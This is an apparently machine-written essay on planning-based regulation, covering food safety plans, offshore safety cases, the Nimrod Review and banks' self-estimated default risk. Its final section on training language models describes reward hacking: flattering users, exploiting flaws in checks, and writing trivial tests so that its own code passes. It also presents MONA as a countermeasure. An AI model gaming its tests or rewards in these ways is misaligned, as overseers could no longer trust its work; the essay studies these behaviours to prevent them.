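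Now suppose the regulator can force the firm to carry out what it discovers. The firm still has a 10% chance of finding a measure that saves it $1 million, but it also has a 10% chance of finding one that benefits only the public and costs the firm $2 million. *E*(*M*) becomes 10% of $1 million minus 10% of $2 million, or −$100,000. The firm would now rather not plan, even if planning cost nothing, so nobody discovers either measure.

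A penalty for not planning can restore the incentive. If planning costs $60,000, the expected penalty *P*1 must exceed $160,000. With a fine of $1 million, the regulator would have to catch more than 16% of the firms that don't plan.

But a firm can avoid that penalty by producing a document that only looks like a plan. It has the least reason to record hazards that inspectors are unlikely to spot and that would be expensive to fix. Coglianese and Lazer recognise that the inside knowledge planning rules are meant to use also lets a firm hide its worst hazards.

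### Three capacities the overseer needs

In scenario B, the regulator may only need to check that the firm made an effort, for example by hiring trained people and having them study its hazards. The firm will then carry out the plan for its own benefit. Where the firm's interests diverge from the public's, Coglianese and Lazer list three things that the regulator needs:

- *Transparent planning.* The regulator must see enough of the firm's data to evaluate it independently. Penalties for false records help, as do protection for whistleblowers and some measurements by outsiders.
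- *Technical capacity.* The regulator must be able to judge whether the proposed plan is consistent with the data.
- *The ability to check execution.* The regulator must find out whether the firm does what the plan says. One visit can confirm that a plant has installed a refrigerator, but checking that workers keep surfaces clean may take an almost continuous presence.

In scenario D, the regulator must also judge whether the firm looked hard enough for hazards.

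Technical capacity is a weaker form of the means condition. The regulator has to recognise a method that won't work, but it doesn't have to know the best method for every plant. Sometimes this is easy, as when one meat plant's plan did not treat *Salmonella* as a likely hazard even though the plant had failed two full sets of *Salmonella* tests. But judging whether a cooking time is long enough for a new product takes a microbiologist. If rules require AI developers to write safety plans, the people reviewing those plans need equivalent expertise.

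More detailed rules can make plans easier to judge. Massachusetts asks for "a good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals, which gives an inspector little to check. The EPA's rule on chemical accidents instead lists eight subjects that operating procedures must cover, including emergency shutdown and restarting afterwards. But detail reduces a firm's freedom to fit the plan to its own plant, and that freedom was the reason for using a planning rule. The FDA compromises by publishing detailed guidance that firms may depart from if they can justify their alternative scientifically.

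A regulator can also let firms hire private auditors, who may specialise in one type of plant and know it better than a government inspector. But auditors have a reason to please the firms that pay them, so the regulator has to check the auditors too, as New Zealand had to check its private building certifiers.

### Approving plans in advance

A regulator can approve each plan before the firm uses it, keep a copy on file without approving it, or examine it later during an inspection or after an accident. At the time of Coglianese and Lazer's study, Canada approved fish processors' plans in advance and the United States did not. Coglianese and Lazer give three reasons for regulators to be involved early. When the regulator can't easily define an acceptable plan beforehand, officials and the firm can work out the details together. Early involvement may also discourage firms from treating the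 plan as mere paperwork. Finally, officials who have seen many plans can share what they know, which makes planning cheaper for the firm.

The main argument against prior approval is cost. The regulator still has to inspect firms later, because a firm can ignore an approved plan. Coglianese and Lazer suggest that the better-funded Canadian regulator could afford both approval and inspections, and that the FDA could not.

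Requiring prior approval of plans can also cause delays. In 2002 the USDA had very few specialists who could judge the science behind meat plants' plans. Its district office in Alameda, California, had two for more than 500 plants, and an official told GAO that reviewing every plan would take them at least four years. If plans had needed prior approval, either new plants would have waited years to open or the specialists would have skimmed the plans. Firms would also have had to wait for a new review whenever they improved a process, or keep using an outdated plan.

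Food regulators can manage without approving plans in advance partly because they can have a bad plan corrected once they find it. Some people may fall ill in the meantime, but one bad plan seldom causes a catastrophe. The case for reviewing plans before work starts is much stronger where the first failure could kill everyone on site.

### What American auditors found

GAO's two audits show how far food regulators fell short of the three capacities in the early years of HACCP.

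FDA inspectors visited seafood firms once a year, without warning, and examined one or two products. GAO estimated that in 48% of inspections in the three districts that produced the most seafood, the firm was not processing the chosen product on the day of the visit. In those cases, the inspectors reviewed the firm's records and generally didn't return, so they could tell whether workers had followed the plan only if the records were accurate.

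Only about a third of the 2,470 products that needed a plan in 1999 had a satisfactory one. Another 542 had no plan, and 1,080 had one with serious deficiencies. The FDA replied that the industry was improving and that its grading was strict, since a plan had to get every major component right. A trade association quoted by Just Food said that a report on slow compliance was no evidence of unsafe seafood. Nobody could settle the argument, because the FDA had not collected data that would show whether seafood had become safer.

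Firms' plans could also repeat the regulator's omissions. The FDA's guide did not list methylmercury, which can damage the nervous system, as a likely hazard in any fish. Yet 9 of 18 samples of imported shark and swordfish that the agency tested in 1998 and 1999 reached or exceeded its action level. The FDA answered that most commercial species contain very little methylmercury and that people seldom eat these two. Either way, a firm that followed the guide could have a complete plan that did not cover methylmercury.

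Meat plants had far more inspectors, about 7,500 federal ones for 5,000 plants. But the USDA did not expect them to judge whether a plan was scientifically sound, because they lacked the expertise. In a statement published by the campaign group Public Citizen, the head of an inspectors' union council complained that the agency had told inspectors that evaluating plans was "not the government's role".

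The USDA sent expert teams to 47 plants it had chosen for their potentially serious safety problems. The teams found significant violations at 44, usually because the hazard analysis was incomplete, though these plants do not represent the whole industry. More worryingly, inspectors had failed to record deficiencies in basic requirements, such as having documents to support the hazard analysis, at about 91% of plants randomly sampled in three districts.

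A clean inspection record was weak evidence that a meat or poultry plant was safe. In fiscal year 2001, inspectors recorded no HACCP violations at 55% of American plants, a figure that USDA officials found surprising. Expert teams had found serious problems in how 43 plants carried out their plans, and at 10 of those plants the regular inspectors had recorded no violations in the previous 12 months.

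Specialists made a clear difference. In one district they examined 59 plants, mostly ones that already showed signs of trouble. The USDA then suspended 3, threatened action against 17 and told another 24 to reassess their plans. It had only 32 specialists in May 2002, and an official estimated that it might need 500, or one for every 10 plants, compared with one for every 250 in Alameda.

Corrections could be slow even after a problem was found. Plants that failed two sets of *Salmonella* tests passed a third an average of 20 months after the first failure. In the districts GAO studied, the USDA let nearly all the plants it suspended keep operating while they made corrections. These arrangements lasted 10 months on average, although USDA guidance allowed 90 days.

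### Whether planning rules reduced harm

Plans can do some good even when regulators check them badly. After HACCP began, the USDA found *Salmonella* less often in every type of meat it sampled, by about 10% to 60%. Illnesses from seven major foodborne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that such comparisons don't rule out other causes. The USDA also introduced its *Salmonella* limits along with HACCP, so we can't tell from the fall in contamination how much the plans contributed.

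Later evidence on food oversight is mixed. In a follow-up, GAO found some improvement in the FDA's programme for imported seafood. The USDA had meanwhile tried letting plant employees examine each carcass while government inspectors checked their work. According to GAO's *Food Safety* (2001), the trial with chickens had several flaws in its design and method, so it was a poor test of whether firms could take over more of the inspection.

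The figures for chemicals have similar weaknesses. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the first of the new planning rules dates from 1992, halfway through that period. Massachusetts reported that toxic emissions fell by 87% during the 1990s, but many other New England states also did better than the national average without a comparable law.

*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) provides much better evidence. Fourteen states adopted planning rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Using data on just over 31,000 plants, Bennear compared those that had to plan with those that did not. The plants under planning rules made larger cuts in the weight of toxic chemicals they released, and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. Comparing changes over time in both groups removes the effect of any national trend that applied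 equally to all the plants, but the states that adopted the rules may have differed in other ways.

Bennear measured pollution using a federal inventory to which firms report their own releases, so a planning rule might change what firms report as well as what they release. According to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of state programmes, closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. The study still finds strong evidence that pollution-prevention programmes can affect toxic releases, which supports Bennear's general conclusion.

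The Massachusetts law is a scenario B rule, so it relies on plans that firms may find profitable to follow. Evidence from such programmes is less informative about scenario D, where a firm would rather not discover the hazard and the regulator has to notice what is missing from the plan.

### Offshore safety cases after Piper Alpha

The crew of an offshore platform live beside a high-pressure oil and gas plant, far from help. On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, a platform in the British North Sea, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded. Oil and gas from pipelines linked to other platforms then fed the fire, and 167 people died.

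A government inspector had visited the platform weeks before the disaster. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found the inspection too superficial to be much use as a test of safety. The disaster involved a missing valve, a bad handover between shifts, the platform's layout and the response from neighbouring platforms. An inspector checking individual pieces of equipment could easily have missed how these would combine.

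In his 1990 report, Cullen recommended that each operator present a *safety case*, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that its installation is acceptably safe. He also recommended moving offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), a specialist safety regulator. Regulations made the safety case a legal requirement in 1992. The operator must identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluate the risks and show that it will reduce them "as low as reasonably practicable". This means taking each further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

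An invented example shows how much a safety decision can depend on the predicted chance of an accident. Suppose a fire wall costs £1 million and would halve the chance of an accident that kills 100 people. If that chance is 1 in 10,000 a year, the wall would save an average of 0.1 lives over 20 years, at a cost of £10 million per life. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, the wall would save an average of one life over the same period, at a cost of £1 million. The operator could plausibly reject the wall in the first case but not in the second. Nobody can measure either probability by watching the platform, so the regulator has to judge the engineering analysis behind the estimate.

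HSE therefore needs people who understand fires and explosions, structures, wells, evacuation and human error. It charges operators for its staff's time on this work. When HSE is satisfied, it "accepts" the case, but the operator remains responsible for safety. HSE also has to inspect the platform afterwards to check whether the crew works as the case describes.

Workers can help with this because they know which procedures their colleagues skip. The National Academies committee noted that offshore workers in Britain and Norway have formal roles in developing, reviewing and implementing safety rules. Offshore workers in the United States have no unions, and the committee could not get their views directly. The committee did not rank the regimes, so its comparison doesn't show that safety cases prevent more disasters.

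### The Nimrod Review and its critics

Everyone involved can sign a safety case that few of them have examined. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that had been in service for decades, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had written a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005 under a contract with the Ministry of Defence.

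Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have revealed that fuel could reach a very hot air duct beside one of the tanks. He found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including this one, and had not made the extent of the gaps clear to the ministry. The independent adviser had endorsed the work without checking it properly. Many people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for so long, so they treated the safety case as a formality.

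All three of the overseer's capacities were weak. The ministry did not see how much analysis was missing, reviewers did not test the case's reasoning, and nobody made sure the unfinished work got done. An operator's good record had also taken the place of evidence about a rare failure.

Haddon-Cave thought the problem went beyond one aircraft. Safety cases, he believed, had become long, obscure documents, written by outside consultants and seldom used by the people running the equipment, and the result was "paper safety". He still wanted to keep them, but recommended that they be short, readable and written by the people who operate the equipment. He also recommended calling them "risk cases", to remind authors to look for danger.

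Defenders of the offshore regime can reply that the Nimrod safety case lacked the outside scrutiny that regime depends on. The ministry owned the aircraft, managed the contract and decided whether the safety case was good enough, while HSE does not own the platforms it regulates. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, argued in 2012 that a safety case regime needs a competent, independent regulator and workforce involvement. A government that requires safety cases without these conditions should not expect the same protection.

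Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made a more fundamental objection in 2011. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She recommended that engineers look for ways the system could be dangerous. Independent reviewers can help by trying to defeat the operator's argument instead of checking that every section is filled in. But they have to know the technology well enough to think of a failure that its designers missed.

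## Bank capital models: relying on the regulated party's own predictions

Platform fires are too rare for anyone to check an offshore operator's estimate of fire risk against events, but outsiders can eventually check banks' predictions. Since 2007 large German banks have estimated how likely each borrower is to default, and regulators have used those estimates to set how much shareholders' money the banks need. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021 working paper; Journal of Finance, 2022) compared the estimates with later defaults. Estimates that affected a bank's capital requirement were too low every year, while the same banks' other estimates were about right or slightly too high.

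### What bank capital is for

A bank lends mostly borrowed money, much of it from depositors. The rest is its *capital*, which belongs to its shareholders, who bear losses first. Suppose a bank lends €100 million, using €92 million from depositors and €8 million of capital. If borrowers fail to repay €5 million, the shareholders lose that amount and the depositors lose nothing. If borrowers fail to repay €10 million, the shareholders lose all €8 million, and the depositors, or a government that insures them, lose the other €2 million.

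Deposit insurance and the prospect of a bailout discourage depositors from rushing to withdraw their money. But they also let shareholders keep the gains from risky lending while others bear some of the losses, so regulators require banks to hold a minimum amount of capital. Regulators want each bank to have enough capital to survive a bad year, and they need to judge whether it does before such a year comes.

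In 1988, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, agreed a simple method for setting how much capital a bank needed. This method, known as Basel I, gave groups of assets risk weights from 0 to 100%. A bank multiplied each asset by its weight, added up the results to get its *risk-weighted assets*, and needed capital equal to 8% of the total. Unsecured loans to companies had a weight of 100%, so €100 million of them required €8 million of capital, however risky the companies were. A bank could therefore earn more interest by lending to riskier companies, without needing more capital.

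### How an estimate sets the requirement

Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks choose between two ways of setting risk weights. Under the *standard approach*, the weight for most unsecured company loans stayed at 100%. Under the *internal ratings-based approach*, the weight depended on the bank's own estimate of the borrower's *probability of default*, the chance that the borrower will default within the next year. If a bank gives each of 1,000 firms a probability of 0.4%, it expects about four of them to default in that year.

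A formula in the rules turns this probability into a risk weight. The table applies Behn and colleagues' figures for a typical borrower to an unsecured loan of €100 million.

| Estimated probability of default | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 65% | €5.19 million |
| 0.49% | 73% | €5.85 million |
| 0.54% | 76% | €6.09 million |
| Standard approach (no estimate) | 100% | €8 million |

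With €60.9 million of capital, a bank could lend €1 billion to firms like this if it estimated their annual probability of default at 0.54%, or about €1.17 billion if it estimated 0.38%. The two estimates differ by fewer than two defaults a year among 1,000 firms.

Regulators must approve each model before it affects the bank's capital requirement. The bank must show that it has used the model for at least three years and that the model is suitable for measuring risk. It must then check the model every year and adjust it if the estimates don't match actual defaults. This is a lot to supervise, since many banks have more than 100 models with thousands of parameters between them. The models rely mainly on companies' accounts but can also include judgements, such as how well a firm is managed. Loan officers can override a result they consider unreasonable, though frequent overrides may lead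 the regulator to ask for a new model.

### Two estimates for the same firm

Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in the study applied to use internal models. Most were large, because the approach was expensive to set up. As regulators approved the models, the banks moved their loans to the new approach one portfolio at a time, over up to five years. During that period, a bank had some company loans under the new approach and others still under the standard one. The bank estimated the probability of default for both, but only the estimates for approved portfolios affected its capital requirement.

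Behn and colleagues used the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. These figures are averages for 2008 to 2012 at the 45 banks.

| | Estimate sets the requirement | Standard approach still applies |
|---|---|---|
| **Yearly loan records** | 237,985 | 59,000 |
| **Estimated probability of default** | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| **Loans in default within a year** | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| **Interest rate** | 8.8% | 7.9% |

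The financial crisis can't easily explain the low estimates. A recession that surprised the banks should have made both sets of estimates too low, and the error should have disappeared in the recovery. In approved portfolios, banks predicted a default rate of 1.53% in 2008, and the actual rate was 3.05%. In 2012, well into the recovery, they predicted 1.60%, and the actual rate was 2.13%.

The two groups might still have contained different kinds of companies. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at firms that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, only one of which had moved its loan to the new approach. Both banks were estimating the same thing, but the estimate was 22 to 29% lower where it affected the bank's capital requirement. Regulators had tended to approve the better models first, which should have made the approved estimates more accurate.

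The economists roughly calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by 76%, from €45.6 billion to €80.3 billion.

### Errors where they saved the most capital

Under the formula, a small reduction in a borrower's estimated probability of default saves the most capital when the borrower looks very safe. Banks' estimates were also furthest from the truth for these borrowers. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted that 0.06% would default, and about 0.53% did. Using the actual default rate would have raised the capital required for €100 million of unsecured loans from €1.9 million to €6.1 million. In the quarter with the highest estimates, the requirement would have risen only from €13.5 million to €14.3 million.

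Banks with less capital gave lower estimates than better-capitalised banks for the same firm in the same year. So did banks that earned more of their income from lending.

Regulators might have noticed errors this large, but they examined models one at a time. If a model covers 100 independent borrowers whose real probability of default is 0.53% a year, there is a 59% chance that none of them defaults in a given year, which would be consistent with an estimate of 0.06%. Behn and colleagues could see the error because they pooled hundreds of thousands of records from many banks, several years after the first approvals. The measurement condition was eventually met for all the loans together, but not for a single model when a regulator had to decide whether to approve it. Approval under those conditions gives little extra reason to trust the bank's estimate, and the same could be true of approving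 an AI system's plan.

### What the comparison shows about intent

Behn and colleagues read the interest rates as a sign that banks knew which loans were riskier. Banks charged the same firm in the same year about one to two percentage points more on loans in approved portfolios. This is suggestive, but it is the weakest part of the evidence. The register does not record interest rates, so the economists inferred them from repayments and company accounts. They could do this for only 11,759 loan records, and the same-firm comparison uses only 1,677 of them. Banks may also charge more for reasons other than risk, such as the borrower having few alternatives.

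Banks did not significantly lower their estimates for existing customers when a portfolio moved to the new approach, which is evidence against the simplest form of cheating. The bias was about 0.8 to 1 percentage point larger in loans they made in the year after the reform than in loans from the year before. But a dishonest bank might have behaved the same way, because a sudden fall in existing estimates would have attracted the regulator's attention.

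The comparison is good evidence that the rule changed the estimates, but it can't show what anyone at a bank knew or intended. Behn and colleagues describe the banks as "underreporting" risk but say they are not suggesting outright fraud.

The participant in Coglianese and Nash's workshop who warned of "legitimate self-delusion" was talking about predictive models in general, but the phrase applies well to bank lending. A loan officer who thinks a firm's management is somewhere between average and good can defensibly record it as good. But if the officer settles every doubtful case the same way, the portfolio's estimated risk will be too low, even though no single entry is false.

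Competition between banks can produce the same result even if no bank biases its estimates. Suppose three banks estimate a firm's probability of default at 0.7%, 1.0% and 1.3%, and the true figure is 1.0%. The estimates are right on average, but the bank with the lowest estimate needs the least capital for the loan, so it can make the cheapest offer and will probably win the customer. The register then records only the 0.7% estimate. Behn and colleagues accept that this "winner's curse" may have contributed to their results. But it doesn't fit the interest rates well, because a bank that won customers by undercutting its rivals should have been charging less.

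Penalties for false reporting would do little about either problem, because the bank would have too little capital for the losses it faced even if its staff were honest.

### The case for internal models

Internal models fix a fault in Basel I, which required as much capital for a safe company loan as for a risky one. Banks also know their borrowers better than a regulator does, and a rule based on internal models gives them a reason to manage risk more carefully.

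The German models did contain useful information. Those in approved portfolios were slightly better than the others at distinguishing firms that later defaulted from firms that did not. But a model can rank firms correctly and still underestimate every probability of default. If the formula had used actual default rates, the capital required for €100 million of unsecured lending would have ranged from €6.1 million in the lowest-risk quarter to €14.3 million in the highest. The standard approach requires €8 million regardless of risk. The total would have been almost the same as under the standard approach, which requires €80.2 billion (8% of the €1,003 billion of unsecured lending). So the models gave good grounds for requiring less capital for safe loans and more for risky ones, but nearly all of the fall in the total came from estimates that were too low.

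Banks that adopted the models increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, particularly to firms with low estimated risk. This may have helped those firms, but Behn and colleagues did not weigh that benefit against the harm from less stable banks. They did note that the reform favoured the largest banks, which are already the hardest to let fail.

Limited evidence suggests that the models would not have worked better if the approval process had given banks more discretion. A more flexible version of the approach lets banks estimate their losses after a default as well as its probability. Loans under that version had lower risk weights but higher losses, although the statistical evidence for the difference was weak. Regulators could instead write the models themselves. Behn and colleagues expect that this would reduce the bias but doubt it would solve the problem, because banks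 would adapt their lending to the official model's errors.

### A limit that does not depend on the bank's model

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed reforms that tightened the rules for estimating risk and set minimum values for banks' estimates. The reforms also introduced an *output floor*, which limits how far internal models can reduce a bank's total requirement. Once the floor is fully in force, a bank must use the larger of the total risk-weighted assets given by its own models and 72.5% of the total that the standard approaches would give.

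Suppose *S* is €100 billion. A bank whose models give €60 billion must use €72.5 billion, which raises its minimum capital from €4.8 billion to €5.8 billion. If its models give €80 billion, the floor has no effect.

A regulator can apply the floor without understanding the bank's models, and a bank already at the floor gains nothing by lowering its estimates further. But the floor is crude, so a bank whose true risk justifies €95 billion can still report €75 billion. A bank at the floor also has less reason to prefer safe borrowers, since replacing a risky loan with a safe one reduces its requirement only if the standard approach also treats the two loans differently.

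The German figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of such a floor. It would have required €58.2 billion for the unsecured loans, compared with €45.6 billion under the banks' estimates and €80.3 billion under actual default rates, closing just over a third of the gap. The real effect would differ, because the floor covers all of a bank's assets together and the 2017 package also revised the standard approaches.

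### The floor in 2026

The floor was originally due to start in January 2022, but governments have been slow to adopt it, and some are now reconsidering it. According to A&O Shearman's *Prudential Regulation In 2026* (2026), about 70% of the Basel Committee's member jurisdictions had implemented the 2017 standards by May 2025 or were about to, but Britain has postponed them until January 2027.

The European Union has applied all the Basel III rules except those on trading risk since January 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks*. The output floor is being phased in, and Walker (2025), in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*, estimated that its full effect would be to raise risk-weighted assets by an average of 8% by 2033. European officials are considering ways to soften the floor. Walker (2026),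 in *Rewriting the output floor*, found that making the temporary reliefs permanent would reduce requirements the most.

American regulators have taken a different route. They currently make the largest banks calculate their capital requirement both by a standard method and with their own models, then meet the stricter result, so the standard result works like a floor of 100%. In March 2026 the regulators proposed to drop the model-based calculation and use a single standardised one, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*. Banks would still use a mixture of models and standard rules for trading risk, but a more restricted one. According to Mondaq's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms To Capital Requirements* (2026), a final version was expected later in the year. Dropping the models would not make the rules stricter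 overall, because the proposals would cut the largest banks' core capital requirements by up to an estimated 4.8%. Wilkes (2026), in *Europe's next chore*, reports that the American rejection of the floor leaves the EU with difficult decisions.

A senior official at France's banking regulator wants the floor reformed for another reason. The official argues that supervisors have already dealt with unjustified variation in banks' risk-weighted assets by reviewing and repairing credit models (Alexander, 2026, *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*). The European Central Bank's reviews involved more than 200 on-site examinations and around 100 staff. But less variation doesn't prove that the estimates are accurate, because models that agree closely can all underestimate risk.

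## Training language models: rewarding results or rewarding steps

Regulators seldom try both types of rule on the same problem, but AI researchers can do so by training the same language model (a program that generates text) on the same tasks with different rewards. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) found that a model rewarded only for final answers got about as many school maths problems right as one that had learned from worked solutions, but more of its right answers rested on wrong reasoning. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) later showed models learning to exploit flaws in the checks on their results. The researchers prevented much of this by training each step without credit for later results, but a model trained this way mainly learns strategies whose value an overseer can see.

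### Feedback on results and feedback on steps

Developers improve language models partly through *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task, a person or program gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Models usually write out their reasoning in steps before answering, so the reward can depend on the answer or on the steps.

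*Outcome-based feedback* rewards the final result. If the problem is 17 × 6, any solution that ends in 102 earns the full reward, however the model got there. *Process-based feedback* rewards each step that an overseer judges to be good. A solution that starts by splitting 17 into 10 and 7 earns some reward for that step, whatever comes later.

Outcome-based feedback closely matches an outcome standard, and it also depends on the measurement condition. Process-based feedback resembles a design standard less closely. It concerns the method, but the overseer judges each step the model proposes instead of prescribing the steps in advance, much as a New Zealand council judged whether an unfamiliar wall would keep out water. The overseer therefore needs only a weaker form of the means condition, the ability to recognise a good step. Imitation is closer to a design standard, because people write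 out full solutions and the model learns to copy their method.

Human judgement is slow and expensive, so developers often train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict it. An outcome reward model estimates whether a solution will reach the right answer, and a process reward model estimates whether each step is correct. Both are proxies, and the model being trained can learn to exploit their mistakes.

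### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. Every answer is a whole number, so a program can check it. They measured *final-answer error*, the share of problems that a model got wrong. For each method, they also asked people to read the solutions to 200 correctly answered problems and mark any wrong steps. The *reasoning error* is the share of these solutions with at least one wrong step.

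One problem is to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model trained on final answers correctly gave 12, but its reasoning included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

The models generated 96 solutions for each problem. The researchers then chose one by taking the most common answer or by using a reward model.

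| How the model learned | How the researchers chose a solution | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward for final answers** | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| **Imitation of human solutions** | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| **Reward for final answers** | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| **Imitation of human solutions** | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
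| **Imitation of human solutions** | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two methods gave similar final-answer errors, although the outcome-based model needed only the numerical answer to each training problem, while imitation needed a full written solution. Outcome-based feedback is therefore the better choice when only the answers matter, but not for a teacher who wants to show pupils the working. The reasoning-error rates are rough estimates because the human raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if a step counted as wrong only when both raters objected to it, and 31.7% if one objection were enough.

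The outcome reward model was surprisingly good at judging steps, even though the researchers had trained it only on whether final answers were right. Its predictions agreed with people's judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. When they used this model's scores as the reward, instead of checking final answers directly, the reasoning error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

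They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the measured result. For example, an assistant may get higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users, so rewarding high ratings would not teach it to behave well.

### A larger experiment favours steps

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) got a different result at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which used MATH, a much harder set of problems. They collected about 800,000 human labels for the steps of 75,000 solutions, then trained reward models based on GPT-4 to pick the best of many solutions to each problem.

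The process reward model estimated the chance that each step was correct and multiplied those chances to score the whole solution. A single doubtful step can therefore give an otherwise good solution a low score. A solution with ten steps, each 98% likely to be correct, scores about 82%, but if one of those steps is only 30% likely to be correct, the score drops to about 25%.

The process reward model picked correct solutions for 78.2% of 500 test problems. The outcome reward model did clearly worse, and only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%.

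This comparison is unfair because the two reward models learned from different sets of solutions. Lightman and colleagues so trained smaller reward models on the same solutions, with their large process model replacing human labellers. Feedback on steps still worked better, however many solutions they used.

The conflict with the earlier experiment is probably smaller than it looks. DeepMind's labellers had judged only 1,560 solutions. In OpenAI's smaller experiments, a little feedback on steps worked about as well as a lot of feedback on outcomes, and the advantage of feedback on steps appeared as the amount of feedback grew. The difficulty of the problems may matter too. If most attempts at a hard problem go wrong somewhere, marking another one wrong teaches the model little. When a ten-step solution goes wrong at step seven, feedback on the outcome shows only that the answer is wrong,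 while feedback on steps also shows that the first six steps were sound.

Lightman and colleagues hoped that developers would adopt feedback on steps because it was safer and more effective. But their labellers could see the correct final answer while they judged the steps, which an overseer of a more capable planner couldn't do. The researchers also used those answers to find convincing wrong solutions for labelling. Being able to measure the result was therefore helping people to judge the method. The experiment also never trained the model that wrote the solutions to score well with the reward model, so it couldn't show whether a model would learn to write steps that only looked correct.

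### Training on answers that a program can check

To train later reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, developers again relied heavily on outcome-based feedback. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program checks the result, such as by comparing a number with the known answer or running code against tests. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek described training its R1 model largely this way. It had also tried process reward models, but gave them up partly because it expected the model to learn to exploit them.

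*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same point about process reward models in general. If developers replace a learned judge of answers with a program but then add a learned judge of steps, the model again has a learned judge to game. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) also cites a 2024 finding that existing process reward models typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH.

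This history doesn't refute Lightman and colleagues, because they compared ways to choose among finished solutions. It suggests that an exact check on the answer that is easy to run can be more useful in training than a grader that scores each step, which gives more information but makes mistakes. The check covers only the answer, so a model can still pass it with the kind of faulty reasoning that Uesato and colleagues found.

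Researchers still work on step judges, but many now derive their labels from results. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), step labels mostly come from human annotators or from sampled continuations. To label a step by sampling, a model might finish the solution eight times from that step. If six attempts reach the right answer, the step scores 75%. This saves human labour, but the score measures how often a step leads to an approved result, so it carries over any fault in how people define that result. *LeanPRM* instead takes its labels from Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. This gives reliable judgements where someone can express the argument formally, as in mathematics.

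The problem is harder when a model acts in the world. Researchers can't use a formal language to check whether opening a particular web page was the right first step in booking a trip. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that researchers training such models estimate the quality of an action from its eventual outcome.

### Reward hacking in one step or several

A model is *reward hacking* when it earns a high reward in a way that its designers would not want if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, divide this into two types. Single-step reward hacking takes only one action. For example, a chatbot may get a good rating for a single reply that flatters a user by agreeing with a false belief. Multi-step reward hacking takes at least two actions, none of which would earn the reward by itself.

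Multi-step hacks are harder to notice because each action may look harmless, and an early one can disable the check on a later one. A long series of actions can also lead to a situation no human has seen before, where people have little basis for judging what happens next.

When developers notice reward hacking, they usually change the reward. That works only if somebody can tell that the behaviour is bad. Farquhar and colleagues wanted a method that would prevent multi-step hacks even if nobody noticed them.

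### How MONA trains one step at a time

Their method is *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (MONA). Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and the rewards that follow. If a model takes *n* actions, training adjusts the first action to increase *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ, sometimes giving later rewards less weight. This teaches the model to plan, but it can also teach the model to use early actions to prepare a later hack.

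MONA removes the later rewards from the sum. To keep the model from becoming short-sighted, an overseer estimates how useful each action will be for the rest of the task. Training then adjusts each action to increase *r* + *a*, where *r* is its immediate reward and *a* is the overseer's approval. The model can still learn to act for the long term, but only from the overseer's estimates.

Suppose a model writes tests for a piece of software, then writes the software, and its reward for the second step depends on whether the software passes those tests. The figures here are invented.

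| | Reward for the tests | Reward for the software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thorough tests** | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| **Trivial tests** | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours trivial tests, because they score 1.8 in total and thorough tests score 1.5. MONA favours thorough tests, because when it trains the first step it compares only that step's scores, which are 0.9 for thorough tests and 0.8 for trivial ones. The overseer only has to rate trivial tests slightly lower, and doesn't have to realise that they are the start of a hack.

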